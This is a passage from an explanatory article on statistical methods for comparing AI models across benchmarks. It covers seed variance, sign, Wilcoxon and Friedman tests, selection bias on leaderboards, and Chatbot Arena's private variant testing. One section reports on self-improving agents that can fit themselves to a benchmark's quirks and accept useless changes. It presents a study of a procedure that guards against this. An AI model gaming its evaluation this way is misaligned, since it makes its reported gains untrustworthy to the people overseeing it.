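|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Natural Questions | 0.60 | 0.53 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| BBH | 0.87 | 0.55 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| HumanEval | 1.11 | 2.03 | 3.1 | 4.0 |

On HellaSwag, a gain of 0.7 points would pass a test based on seeds, but the choice of questions could explain it. Wang worries about this mistake. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people typed into Google, a gain of 1.3 points would pass a test based on question sampling, but retraining the same recipe could easily produce it. Variation between seeds was larger than the sampling standard error on five of the 13 benchmarks.

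If a new training seed only changed which questions a model happened to get right, independently for each question, the variation between seeds could never exceed the sampling standard error. On HellaSwag, the variation is well below that limit, so the ten models may have been equally good. It is slightly above the limit on Natural Questions and far above it on BBH, which suggests that some runs produced better models than others. Wang acknowledges in an appendix that training seeds, unlike the seeds used to generate answers, can correlate errors across questions.

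*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) tested whether random seeds that produce high scores on some test images also do so on others. Jordan trained small image classifiers 60,000 times for each of several training lengths and split the 10,000 test images into two halves. After 64 passes through the training data, the best quarter of the models on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. The differences between runs were almost entirely luck with particular images, so retraining to find a better model would have been pointless. After only four passes, models that did well on one half tended to do well on the other. Language models usually see most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, so the short runs may be the closer comparison, although image classifiers are very different from language models.

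Wang is therefore right that variation between seeds is not enough to support a claim about general ability, but a claim about recipes also needs more than the sampling error from one run of each. The two figures can't simply be added, because both include luck with individual questions. Sellam and colleagues combine them with a method they call the Multi-Bootstrap. It randomly samples both the training runs and the questions with replacement, recalculates the difference between recipes, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results reflects both kinds of uncertainty.

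In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues repeated training 200 times for each source of randomness on five tasks, including image classification and language understanding. Resampling the data caused the most variance, and changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much. They recommended varying as many sources as possible at once, instead of changing only the starting weights and treating the resulting variance as the total noise.

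### Repeating the training

The earlier formula for the number of reruns also gives the number of training runs needed for each recipe if σ is the standard deviation between seeds. Detecting a true gain of 1 point on Natural Questions with 80% power would take six runs of each recipe. Few groups can afford to pretrain twelve large models to compare two datasets, so they usually repeat runs only for their smallest models.

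*ReScraper* (2026), which presents a method for cleaning web pages, compares five training runs of a 400-million-parameter model on its own data with five on a rival dataset. On a composite benchmark score called Core, the models trained on its data averaged 0.154 and those trained on the rival's averaged 0.142, with standard deviations of about 0.004. The worst run on its data beat the best run on the rival's, and the p-value was below 0.1%. These results establish that the paper's data is better for models of this size on this score, but the noise at larger sizes has not been measured.

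Three runs are a common compromise, but they give only a rough idea of the noise. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), a study of training with low-precision numbers, trained one recipe three times and used the range of scores as a tolerance, warning that it might be too narrow. The range probably is too narrow, because a fourth run of the same recipe would fall outside it half the time.

Researchers can learn more from a few runs by pairing them. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale* used each of three seeds to train one model with the new method and one without it. The ordinary models' averages differed by up to 0.5 points, but the gains were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, a spread of only 0.2, probably because the two models in each pair shared some of the same random variation. Pairing helped less on BLiMP, a test of grammar, where the gain ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. With only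 one seed, the paper could have reported that the method either harmed or improved the model's grammar.

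## Counting the datasets on which one method beats another

An average over benchmarks depends on how each benchmark is weighted and scored. Counting wins avoids both choices, which may be why papers often report that a method "wins on 9 of 10 datasets".

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) explains how to test such claims for classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into categories. It treats each dataset as one observation, so ten datasets give ten observations, whether each contains a hundred questions or a million. The relevant noise is how much the gap between the two methods varies from one dataset to the next.

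Demšar found no established procedure for comparing classifiers in papers from a leading machine-learning conference between 1999 and 2003. Depending on the year, 4% to 16% of the papers that compared classifiers counted only the statistically significant wins, and at most 10% averaged scores over datasets. Abuah (2026), in *TACET*, cites a later survey of 180 language-processing papers, of which only 63 checked significance and 36 used a correct test.

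### Nine wins out of ten

The sign test counts the datasets on which each method wins. It is McNemar's test with datasets in place of questions. If two methods are equally good, each dataset is like a coin toss, with either method equally likely to win. Ten tosses can fall in 1,024 ways, and 11 of those give nine or more heads. Doubling that to allow for a win by either method gives nine wins out of ten a p-value of 22/1,024, or 2%. Eight wins out of ten give 11%, so the result on one dataset can determine whether the p-value falls below the usual 5% threshold.

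As with flipped questions, even a clean sweep isn't significant with fewer than six. With 20 datasets, a method needs 15 wins. (Demšar's table of required wins is slightly too generous in places. It accepts 11 out of 14 at the 5% level, but the exact p-value is 5.7%.)

The sign test ignores the size of each win, so it works even when a point on one dataset means something different from a point on another, but it has low power. A method that would win on 80% of all possible tasks has only a 38% chance of winning on nine or more out of ten. Demšar considers the test too weak to be generally useful.

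### Ranking the differences

Demšar instead recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also uses the relative sizes of the differences. Suppose a new method has the following leads on ten datasets, in percentage points, sorted by absolute value.

| Difference | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −0.5 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.8 | +0.9 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

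The ranks of the two losses add up to 1 + 4 = 5, and those of the eight wins to 50. If the methods were equally good, each rank would be equally likely to belong to a win or a loss, so all 1,024 possible patterns would again be equally likely. In ten of them the losing ranks add up to 5 or less: no losses, a loss at any one of ranks 1 to 5, or losses at ranks 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 1 and 4, or 2 and 3. Doubling that count gives a p-value of 20/1,024, or 2%. The sign test gives 11% for the same data because it doesn't account for how small the two losses are.

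A t-test on the ten differences gives a similar p-value, 1.3%. But if the largest gain had been 12 points instead of 1.2, the t-test's p-value would have risen to 20%, because one extreme value increases the estimated noise more than it raises the average. The Wilcoxon result would not have changed, since the largest gain would still have rank 10. Demšar lists this robustness as an advantage of the Wilcoxon test, and also that it doesn't require the differences to be normally distributed. The test does assume that the differences would be spread symmetrically around zero if neither method were better, and ten datasets are too few to check this.

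### When the datasets and the questions disagree

Now suppose each of the ten datasets has 1,000 questions and a flip rate of 5%. The standard error of each difference is then 0.7 points, so a gain has to reach 1.4 points to be significant on its own. None of the ten gains is that large, but together they are significant.

Counting only significant wins, as some researchers would, discards the evidence from the other wins. Demšar imagines one algorithm beating another on 1,000 out of 1,000 datasets, but never significantly. Any one of these wins could be due to chance, but it is very unlikely that all of them are.

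In *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, Rotem Dror and colleagues reanalyzed a comparison of two parsers, Mate and Redshift. Parsers are programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences. Mate scored 0.4 to 1.0 points higher on all seven kinds of English text tested, from news to telephone conversations. Only two of the gains were significant on their own, but the sign test gives a p-value of 1.6% for seven wins out of seven.

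Two methods can differ significantly on individual datasets without either tending to be better across them. Dror and colleagues also compared two methods of labeling words as nouns, verbs and so on in 23 languages. One method, MIMICK, did significantly better than its rival, Char→Tag, in four languages and significantly worse in seven. Over all 23 languages, it scored higher in 13 and lower in 10, for a p-value of 68% with the sign test and about 90% with the Wilcoxon test.

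Too few datasets can also hide a real difference. If a model leads on five large benchmarks by five standard errors each, its superiority on all five is beyond reasonable doubt. But neither a two-sided sign test nor a two-sided Wilcoxon test can give a p-value below 6%, because each benchmark counts as only one observation.

### Several methods at once

The Friedman test extends the approach to more than two methods. It ranks the K methods on each of N datasets, with 1 for the best, and averages each method's ranks to get its R. If all the methods were equally good, each R would be close to (K + 1)/2. The test statistic measures how far the average ranks are from that value:

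χ² = 12N/(K(K + 1)) × [ΣR² − K(K + 1)²/4]

Demšar's example compares four versions of C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, on 14 datasets. One uses the standard settings, and the other three tune one or both of two settings. The average ranks are 3.14 for the standard version and 2.89, 2.00 and 1.96 for the tuned ones. The statistic is 9.28, with a p-value of about 3%, so the versions probably aren't all equally good.

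To find out which ones differ, the Nemenyi test requires the average ranks of two methods to be at least this far apart:

q × √(K(K + 1)/(6N))

Here q grows with the number of methods because there are more pairs to compare. For four methods at the 5% level it is 2.57, so the required gap is 1.25. The largest actual gap is 1.18, so the test can't identify any pair that differs. If the plan had been to compare each tuned version only with the standard one, the required gap would have been 1.16, and the best version would have exceeded it. García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"*, later proposed more powerful procedures for comparing all pairs.

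The gap between two methods' average ranks depends on which other methods are in the table. Suppose A beats B on seven of ten datasets. With no other methods, their average ranks differ by 0.4, short of the 0.62 required for significance. Now suppose the table also includes three methods that score between A and B on the seven datasets where A wins, but on none of the three where B wins. The gap grows to 2.5, above the new requirement of 1.93, even though A's and B's scores haven't changed. Wilcoxon tests on each pair, corrected for the number of pairs, avoid this problem.

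### New questions or new tasks

A win count can support a claim about the tasks tested or about tasks in general. Let s be the standard error of the difference on each dataset, and let τ be the standard deviation of the true gain from one task to another. The standard error of the average gain over N datasets is then

for new questions on the same tasks: s/√N

for new tasks: √(s² + τ²)/√N

Suppose a new method gains an average of 1 point on ten datasets, the standard error of the gain on each dataset (s) is 0.7 points, and the standard deviation of true gains across tasks (τ) is 3 points. The standard error of the average gain is 0.22 points for a claim about those ten tasks, which makes the gain highly significant, but 0.97 points for a claim about tasks in general, so the gain could easily be chance. More questions per dataset would reduce s but not τ. Even if the true average gain over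 all tasks were exactly 1 point, with gains following a normal curve, the new method would do worse on about 37% of tasks.

The sign test can be used for claims about ten fixed datasets or about tasks in general, but the assumptions differ. For the fixed datasets, it tests the global null, that the methods don't differ on any of them, and requires only that the chance errors on different datasets be independent. For tasks in general, it tests whether the new method wins on more than half of a larger population of tasks, and the ten datasets have to be independent random draws from that population.

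Few benchmark suites are random samples of tasks. Researchers choose benchmarks because they are well known, easy to run or suited to the method. Suppose two methods each win on half of all tasks, but the new one wins on 70% of the kind its developers tend to pick. Its chance of winning on at least nine of ten benchmarks rises from 1% with random selection to 15% with the developers' selection, even if nobody sees any results before choosing.

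Benchmarks also overlap in what they test. If ten benchmarks were five pairs of near-duplicates, winning all ten would be more like winning five out of five, and the p-value would be 6% instead of 0.2%. Having separate questions in the duplicates wouldn't solve this problem for a claim about new tasks, because the true gains within each pair would still be similar.

Demšar's assumptions fit older machine learning better than language models. A classifier was trained separately on each dataset, so ten datasets usually meant ten training runs, whereas a language model is trained once and then tested on all ten benchmarks. This matters when the claim is about the training method, because a lucky run can raise all ten scores together, as in the comparison of pretraining data.

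So for language models, the narrower claim about fixed benchmarks is usually safer. A win count still reasonably describes how widely a method helps, but the p-value for "tasks in general" is calculated as if the benchmarks had been sampled from a wider population of tasks, which they weren't.

### Better on at least u of N datasets

Rejecting the global null shows only that a method is better on at least one dataset, but researchers who report nine wins out of ten usually want to claim more. Dror and colleagues therefore use the partial conjunction test, mentioned earlier for compressed models, to find the largest number u for which the data support the claim "better on at least u of these N datasets".

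The test starts from one-sided p-values for the separate datasets, sorted from smallest to largest. Suppose the claim is false, so that at most u − 1 datasets have a real gain. In the worst case, those gains are so large that they produce the u − 1 smallest p-values. The other N − u + 1 p-values then come from datasets with no gain, so a test of the global null on these alone is a fair test of the claim. There are two versions:

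- For datasets that may depend on each other, the Bonferroni version multiplies the smallest remaining p-value by the number remaining: (N − u + 1) × p₍ᵤ₎, where p₍ᵤ₎ is the u-th smallest of all.
- For independent datasets, the Fisher version applies Fisher's method to all the remaining p-values.

Researchers test u = 1, then u = 2 and so on, and stop at the first p-value above 5%. The probability of overstating the number of datasets on which one method beats the other is then at most 5%.

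At u = 1 no p-values are set aside, and the procedure tests the global null. At u = N only the largest p-value remains, and both versions compare it directly with 5%. The claim "better on all N" therefore requires every test to pass at 5%, but it needs no correction, as with the earlier claim of equivalence on every benchmark. If any dataset has no real gain, we can wrongly make the claim only if that dataset's test gives a false positive, which has at most a 5% chance. As with equivalence, power falls as N grows.

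For Mate and Redshift, the seven p-values are 0.005, 0.038, 0.082, 0.091, 0.097, 0.098 and 0.166. The table shows the result for each u. Each p-value in the table must be at least as high as the one above it, because a claim about more datasets can't be better supported than a claim about fewer.

| Claim | Bonferroni version | Fisher version |
|---|---|---|
| Better on at least 1 of 7 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
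| At least 2 | 0.23 | 0.004 |
| At least 3 | 0.41 | 0.012 |
| At least 4 | 0.41 | 0.024 |
| At least 5 | 0.41 | 0.045 |
| At least 6 | 0.41 | 0.083 |
| All 7 | 0.41 | 0.17 |

The Fisher version supports a claim of five datasets, although only two were significant separately, because several p-values near 0.09 are unlikely to occur together by chance. But it can't identify which five. For that, Dror and colleagues use Holm's method, which always gives the same number of datasets as the Bonferroni version and here identifies only news magazines.

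The count of five is sensitive to the threshold, dropping to two at 1% instead of 5%. It also depends on the assumption that the seven results are independent, which is doubtful for a claim about the parsing methods if one training run of each parser produced all seven scores.

### Naive and corrected counts

The table shows the number of higher scores, the usual count of significant results and the two corrected counts for each of the paper's five comparisons.

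| Comparison | Datasets | Higher score | p < 0.05 | Bonferroni count | Fisher count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing: Mate and SpaCy | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Parsing: Mate and Redshift | 7 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Word labeling: MIMICK and Char→Tag | 23 | 13 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| Review sentiment: AE-SCL-SR and MSDA | 12 | 11 | 10 | 6 | not valid |
| Word similarity: word2vec and GloVe | 12 | 11 | 8 | 6 | not valid |

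Mate's gains over SpaCy are large enough that every counting method gives the same result. In the last two rows, the datasets overlap, so only the Bonferroni count is valid. In the sentiment task, for example, a system is trained on reviews of one kind of product and tested on reviews of another. Four kinds of product give 12 combinations but only four test sets, so a set of book reviews that happened to favor one method would help it in three combinations. The corrected count falls from ten to six.

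A simulation in the paper shows how ignoring such overlaps can lead to false conclusions. It compared two equally good methods on 100 datasets, 66 of which were in two groups with correlated results. The Fisher version found at least one false gain in 23% of the runs, the Bonferroni version in 4.6%, and counting significant results in 94%.

The MIMICK row contains a mistake. It lists MIMICK as better in at least 16 languages, but MIMICK scored higher in only 13. The p-values seem to measure whether the two methods differ in either direction, while the test requires evidence that MIMICK is better. Dror and colleagues also name Tamil, Basque and Indonesian among the six languages where MIMICK wins, but their table shows Char→Tag ahead in all three.

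None of the 23 p-values is above 0.5, which suggests that each is one-sided in favor of whichever method did better. If so, the p-values for the ten languages on which MIMICK did worse should be subtracted from 1. Both versions of the test then support an advantage for MIMICK on only three languages: Hungarian, Chinese and Czech. The word-similarity row has a smaller error of the same kind. GloVe did better on one of the six datasets credited to word2vec, so the corrected count is five.

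These errors show how a win count can be wrong even before any correction for multiple tests, though they don't affect the method itself. A table that reports only "significant" results doesn't show the direction of each difference.

### Wilcoxon tests over languages

Current papers use these tests too. *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (Mazumder, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that translate a question into English, work out the answer in English and translate it back. The last step normally receives only the English answer, but the new design also gives it the original question, its translation and the English reasoning. The added context helps when a word is ambiguous. For example, the standard system was asked in Malay what people eat first when breaking the Ramadan fast, and it translated the answer "dates" as calendar dates.

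The researchers compared the two designs with three models on ten benchmarks, for a total of 30 comparisons. In each, they treated the languages as the sample, applied the Wilcoxon test to the differences and corrected with Benjamini–Hochberg. The new design was significantly better in 18 comparisons and significantly worse in two, with no significant difference in the other ten.

The 18 wins were spread unevenly across the three models. The new design was better on nine of the ten benchmarks with Llama 3.1 8B, six with Mistral 7B and only three with GPT-4o mini, the strongest model. It may therefore mainly correct mistakes that better models don't make, as Mazumder and colleagues suggest.

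Significance also depended on the number of languages. On Aya, a set of open-ended questions in six languages, Mistral's score rose by 2.3 points and five of the six languages improved, but the gain was not significant. On Belebele, a reading test, a gain of 1.3 points was significant with 121 languages. (The two benchmarks use different scores, so the sizes of the gains aren't directly comparable.)

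Belebele uses translations of the same passages and questions, and many of its 121 languages are closely related, so the results for each language are not independent observations. If the new design happens to help with one passage, it may help in dozens of languages at once. The p-values on translated benchmarks are therefore probably too low, and the correction for 30 comparisons doesn't address that.

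### A Bayesian alternative

With enough datasets, the Wilcoxon test can detect differences too small to matter. In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) compared two versions of a decision-tree program, J48 and J48gr, on 54 datasets. The test gave a p-value below 0.1%, although nearly all the differences were tiny. They argue that machine-learning researchers should stop using significance tests and instead calculate the probability that one method is better by a margin that matters.

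For several datasets, they recommend a hierarchical model, which Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016) describe in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*. Like the random-effects models described earlier, it treats the true differences as draws from one population and allows for more noise on some datasets than on others. The Wilcoxon test, by contrast, treats a noisy difference like a precise one. The hierarchical model estimates the differences together and pulls each estimate toward the overall average, which makes the estimates more accurate on the whole.

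The model then predicts the difference on an untested dataset, counting differences of less than 1 percentage point as practical equivalence. For J48 and J48gr, equivalence is almost certainly the most likely outcome. For two other classifiers, naive Bayes and AODE, the Wilcoxon test favored AODE with a p-value of about one in a million, but the hierarchical model gives only a 72% probability that the most likely outcome is a lead for AODE of more than 1 point, and a 28% probability that it is equivalence.

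This answers the question about new tasks more directly than a p-value does, but it still assumes that the tested datasets represent the population. With ten benchmarks instead of 54, the estimated spread would be much less certain. The 1-point margin is a default, which Corani and colleagues say researchers may change. Under that default, a method that gained exactly 0.8 points on every benchmark would count as equivalent to its predecessor, however many benchmarks were tested.

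## Reporting the best of many variants or benchmarks

A method that wins on nine out of ten benchmarks is less impressive if its developers ran it on twenty and left out the other ten. The same is true of a score chosen as the best among many versions of a model. Every reported number may be correct, but scores raised by luck were more likely to be reported. Statisticians call the resulting upward bias a selection effect, or the winner's curse when it concerns the top result.

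### The best of twenty equal variants

Suppose a team trains 20 equally good variants of a model and tests each on a benchmark with a standard error of 1.5 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best variant's score will therefore overstate its true performance by an average of 1.87 × 1.5 = 2.8 points.

| Equal variants tried | Average overstatement of the best (points) |
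|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 3.8 |

Most of the bias comes from the first few variants. The table assumes that the variants' errors are independent, but variants that answer the same questions share part of their error. The shared part raises or lowers all their scores together, so it doesn't affect which variant scores highest. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, only √(1 − 0.5), or about 71%, of the standard error affects the choice, and the overstatement with 20 variants falls to 2.0 points.

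Real variants also differ in quality. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point and their errors are independent, the best of 20 scores on average 3.4 points above the typical variant. About 1.0 of those points is real and 2.3 are luck, so picking the top scorer does find a better model, but its score exaggerates the improvement.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) used 11 open models to examine systems that researchers had tuned on a benchmark. Reporting the best variant's own score consistently overstated performance. Adding a confidence interval left the bias unchanged, because the interval is centered on the same inflated score.

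### The best eight of twenty benchmarks

Suppose a new model is exactly as good as the old one on 20 benchmarks, and the standard error of each difference is 1.5 points. On average, the largest observed gain will be 2.8 points, the second largest 2.1 and the eighth largest 0.5. If the developers publish only the best eight results, the published gains will average 1.4 points.

If these eight are treated as the only results, Stouffer's method gives a combined z-score of about 2.6 and a one-sided p-value of 0.4%. The z-score would exceed 1.96 about four times in five. All eight gains would be positive 87% of the time, and a sign test on eight wins out of eight gives a p-value of 0.8%. If the developers had published all 20 results, the average gain would have been close to zero, with a standard error of 0.34 points.

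Developers can do this without meaning to mislead. Some benchmarks do become too easy, contain errors or stop being relevant. But a team that has already seen the scores will probably look harder for these faults in the benchmarks where its model did badly.

### Why the published table is not enough

Corrections for multiple tests, such as Holm's, don't help here, because the combined result is a single test and twelve results are missing from the table.

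Abuah gives the example of two clinical trials that report the same benefit in a subgroup of patients, with the same p-value. In one trial, the subgroup is everyone over 65, which the researchers could define before the trial began. In the other, it is the patients who responded to treatment, which the researchers could define only after measuring everyone. The second result is much weaker evidence, but this difference cannot be calculated from the p-values.

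The missing information is how many results there were and how the reported ones were chosen. A reader who knew that the eight gains were the best of 20 could simulate 20 null results many times, keep the best eight each time, and find that a z-score of 2.6 is average for results selected this way.

A long list of small, noisy gains without a single loss is a reason to ask what else the developers ran. If a model had a true gain of 1.4 points on each of eight benchmarks, with the same standard error, the results would include at least one loss 79% of the time. But some tables with no omitted results also show only gains.

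### Inflated scores at the top of leaderboards

If question-level results are public for every model on a leaderboard, one can estimate how much ranking alone inflates the top score. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) did this for 14 benchmarks. They drew thousands of random samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on each sample and recorded how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then averaged this excess and scaled it to the full number of tasks to estimate the inflation.

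The estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. SWE-bench Verified had 173 entries at the time, and its two tied leaders each scored 79.2%, which the correction lowered to 78.3%. To check the correction, the researchers ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. In this test, the correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

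Xu and colleagues also point out that the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and that seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. That comparison is a little unfair to the new leaders because the previous leader's score was inflated too, so much of the bias cancels in the difference. Sampling error is a better reason for doubt, because the median increase was 0.8 points, or four tasks, and the paired standard error for two models on this benchmark is about 1.9 points.

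The correction covers only the entries on the leaderboard. It can't account for versions that a developer tested and never submitted.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by votes rather than by correct answers. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their ratings. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the votes between two models, and a 14-point lead to about 52%.

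In April 2025, a team that included researchers from Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the site, published *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The paper showed that some companies had been testing several unreleased versions of a model on the site under code names and could then publish only the best. To count these versions, the researchers collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 to Google. They found none from academic laboratories. (The abstract of the later conference version refers to "one provider" instead of Meta.)

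The paper's estimate of the resulting inflation is less reliable than its count. The researchers simulated variants with ratings scattered around 1,200 and recorded the highest rating. They report in the summary that testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but in the main text they give about 50 points for twenty. These figures can't both be right, because more variants can't produce a smaller gain.

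The site's operators, now called Arena, replied that the simulation had nothing to do with real ratings because its result depended on a spread that the researchers had picked arbitrarily. Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation confused finding a truly better variant, which is part of a benchmark's purpose, with benefiting from luck in the votes. In the operators' own simulation, testing 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each raised the best score by about 11 points.

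The two sides roughly agree on the size of the gain from luck. The paper's appendix estimates a standard error of 6.3 points for a rating after 3,000 votes, and a bias of 17.7 points from reporting the best of 50 identical variants. The 17.7-point figure comes from an approximation that is too high for 50 variants, and the exact average is 14 points. The larger estimates come from variants that truly differ, as the table shows for 50 variants.

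| True spread between variants | Lead of the chosen variant over a typical one | Real | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 20 points | 47 | 43 | 4 |

The appendix calls the whole gain in the second row, about 56 points, a bias. If the company releases the variant it chose, most of that gain is a real advantage with the site's voters, so the operators are right on this point. The gain may still mislead anyone who reads the rating as a measure of general quality. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the version of Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard was customized for human preference. They added the publicly released version separately.

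The researchers also tried private testing themselves. They submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, which got ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena objected that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. Arena is right, and because the gap is noise, choosing the higher rating would have raised the model's rank without any improvement in the model.

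Hidden variants also make the usual test for first place unreliable. As explained earlier, a test between the winner and the runner-up needs no correction when all the competitors are in the table. But suppose one company privately tests 27 variants, a rival submits one model, and all 28 are equally good. If their errors are independent and the same size, the best of the 27 would beat the rival by a statistically significant margin about 24% of the time, instead of the 2.5% expected for a single variant. A full table would have included other variants with scores close to the winner's.

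### What Arena has changed

Arena's main defense is that it keeps collecting votes after a model's release, so the bias fades. If the old votes stay in the calculation, an 11-point bias after 3,000 votes would still be 6.6 points after 2,000 more, and it would take 30,000 new votes to reduce it to 1 point. Counting only votes cast after the release would remove the bias immediately.

In its reply, Arena promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the resulting score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Arena added a similar label, "preliminary", on September 18, 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The label is broader than the promise because it applies to any model that was first tested anonymously. But Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which contains the current rules, says only that the label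 stays until there are "enough" fresh votes.

Under LMArena's amended *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the site also began to list retired models publicly in June 2025 and promised to release all the votes behind the leaderboard from that July. The current rules commit it to releasing only portions of the data. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, has a rule for models that get a score shortly before their public release. The company behind the model must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the score if the released model is different.

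Companies may still test several variants privately, see the results and withdraw the ones they don't want. Arena doesn't allow this for a model that is already public. Once testing of such a model starts, it runs to the end and Arena publishes the score. The rules don't require a company to disclose how many variants it tried, so readers still lack the number they need to estimate the bias.

### Agents that test themselves on one benchmark

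Some AI agents now improve their own code, prompts or tools by proposing changes, testing them on a benchmark and keeping those that score higher. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways this loop can accept a change that doesn't help. It picks the best of several candidates in each round, which is the selection effect described above. It runs many rounds, so false positives accumulate. And earlier test results shape later candidates, so the agent can gradually fit itself to the quirks of the benchmark's questions.

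Corrections for multiple tests can handle the first two problems but not the third, because they assume that nobody designed the candidates with knowledge of the test questions. Sun and colleagues propose a procedure called REUSE that limits this knowledge. After each round, the agent learns only which candidate, if any, was accepted, and sees no scores or results on individual questions.

This makes the possibilities countable. Suppose the agent proposes K candidates per round and has had p changes accepted before round t. The accepted changes could have fallen in C(t−1, p) different sets of rounds, with K possible winners each time, which gives C(t−1, p) × K^p possible histories. Each history fixes the next candidates without any further information from the test set. REUSE therefore corrects for every comparison that could have happened, as well as those that did. With an overall error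 rate of α, each comparison gets an error budget of

δ = α / [t(t+1) × (p+1)(p+2) × C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1)]

A candidate has to beat the current system in a one-sided McNemar test at a fixed fraction of this level. REUSE uses the remainder for a lower limit on the size of the gain. With α at 5% and eight candidates per round, δ is 0.16% in the first round and about one in 77 trillion by round 50, after three accepted changes.

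Sun and colleagues tested the procedure on programs that predict the type of forest cover on a piece of land. A small language model proposed up to eight changes to the program in each of 200 rounds. The researchers repeated this 30 times with each acceptance rule and measured the true effect of every accepted change on 50,000 separate examples. The table shows the results with a test set of 2,000 examples. A change counts as false if it did not improve the program's results on the 50,000 separate examples.

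| Rule for accepting changes | Accepted per run | False changes in 30 runs | Share false | True final gain | Overstatement of the final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 13.0 | 75 | 19% | 7.0 | 0.4 |
| Evolving population ("Elite") | 14.3 | 89 | 21% | 6.7 | 0.5 |
| McNemar test at 5% | 6.4 | 4 | 2% | 6.5 | 0.3 |
| Bonferroni for all rounds | 1.3 | 0 | 0% | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 0% | 7.0 | 0.05 |

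None of the about 96 changes that REUSE accepted were false, but this is compatible with a true rate of false changes of up to about 3%. REUSE gained far more than the Bonferroni rule, probably because it is much less strict in the early rounds, when large improvements are still available.

The simplest rule, which accepts the highest score, did just as well. About a fifth of the changes it accepted were useless or harmful, but they did so little damage that the program's final gain was still 7 points. Such changes matter more if each one adds cost or risk, or if someone wants to know which changes worked.

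REUSE also suits this task because large improvements were available. If two systems disagree on 10% of questions, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect in the first round, by the paper's formula, is 2.7 points with 2,000 questions and 5.3 points with 500. By round 50, after three accepted changes, the smallest detectable gain with 2,000 questions is 5.7 points. REUSE would therefore reject almost every change from an agent that improves by one point at a time. The guarantee also requires a test set that had no influence on the search, which is hard to ensure if the language model may have seen a public benchmark in training.

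### Preventing the bias

A fresh test set is the most reliable remedy. If a team chooses the best of 20 variants on one set of questions and then tests only the winner on another, the second score has no selection bias, however many variants there were. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), scores on the questions used for selection overstated a loop's final gain by 10.8 points with 16 questions, 6.1 with 64 and 1.8 with 256. The paper also tried an easier remedy, shrinking each winner's lead by the share that was probably luck. This mostly removed the average bias, but with 16 questions the results in some settings were still off by up to 8.5 points. A test set is no longer fresh once its results influence the next round of development.

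Choosing benchmarks after seeing the results is easier to prevent. Developers can name the whole suite and one primary measure in advance, then report every result. The primary measure is needed because developers with a fixed suite can still choose how to weight the benchmarks, and whether Galleon or Dreadnought was ahead depended only on the weighting. If there is no such plan, readers can at least compare the suite with the one in the developer's previous announcement and look up any benchmarks that were dropped.

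A published table doesn't show how many comparisons were made, but a log of every comparison does. Abuah's Tacet, a programming tool for statistical analyses, automatically records which results an analyst has looked at. Each claim uses up part of a limited error budget, and claims that the data support restore some of it. Abuah applied Tacet to 134 entries on SWE-bench Verified, whose ranking implies 8,911 claims that one entry beats another. When the claims were tested in order of rank or submission date, none were supported within the budget. In some random orders, several hundred were, so the order also has to be fixed in advance.

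A related problem is checking the results while a test is still running and stopping when they look good. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked their ranking 200 times as results came in. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs.

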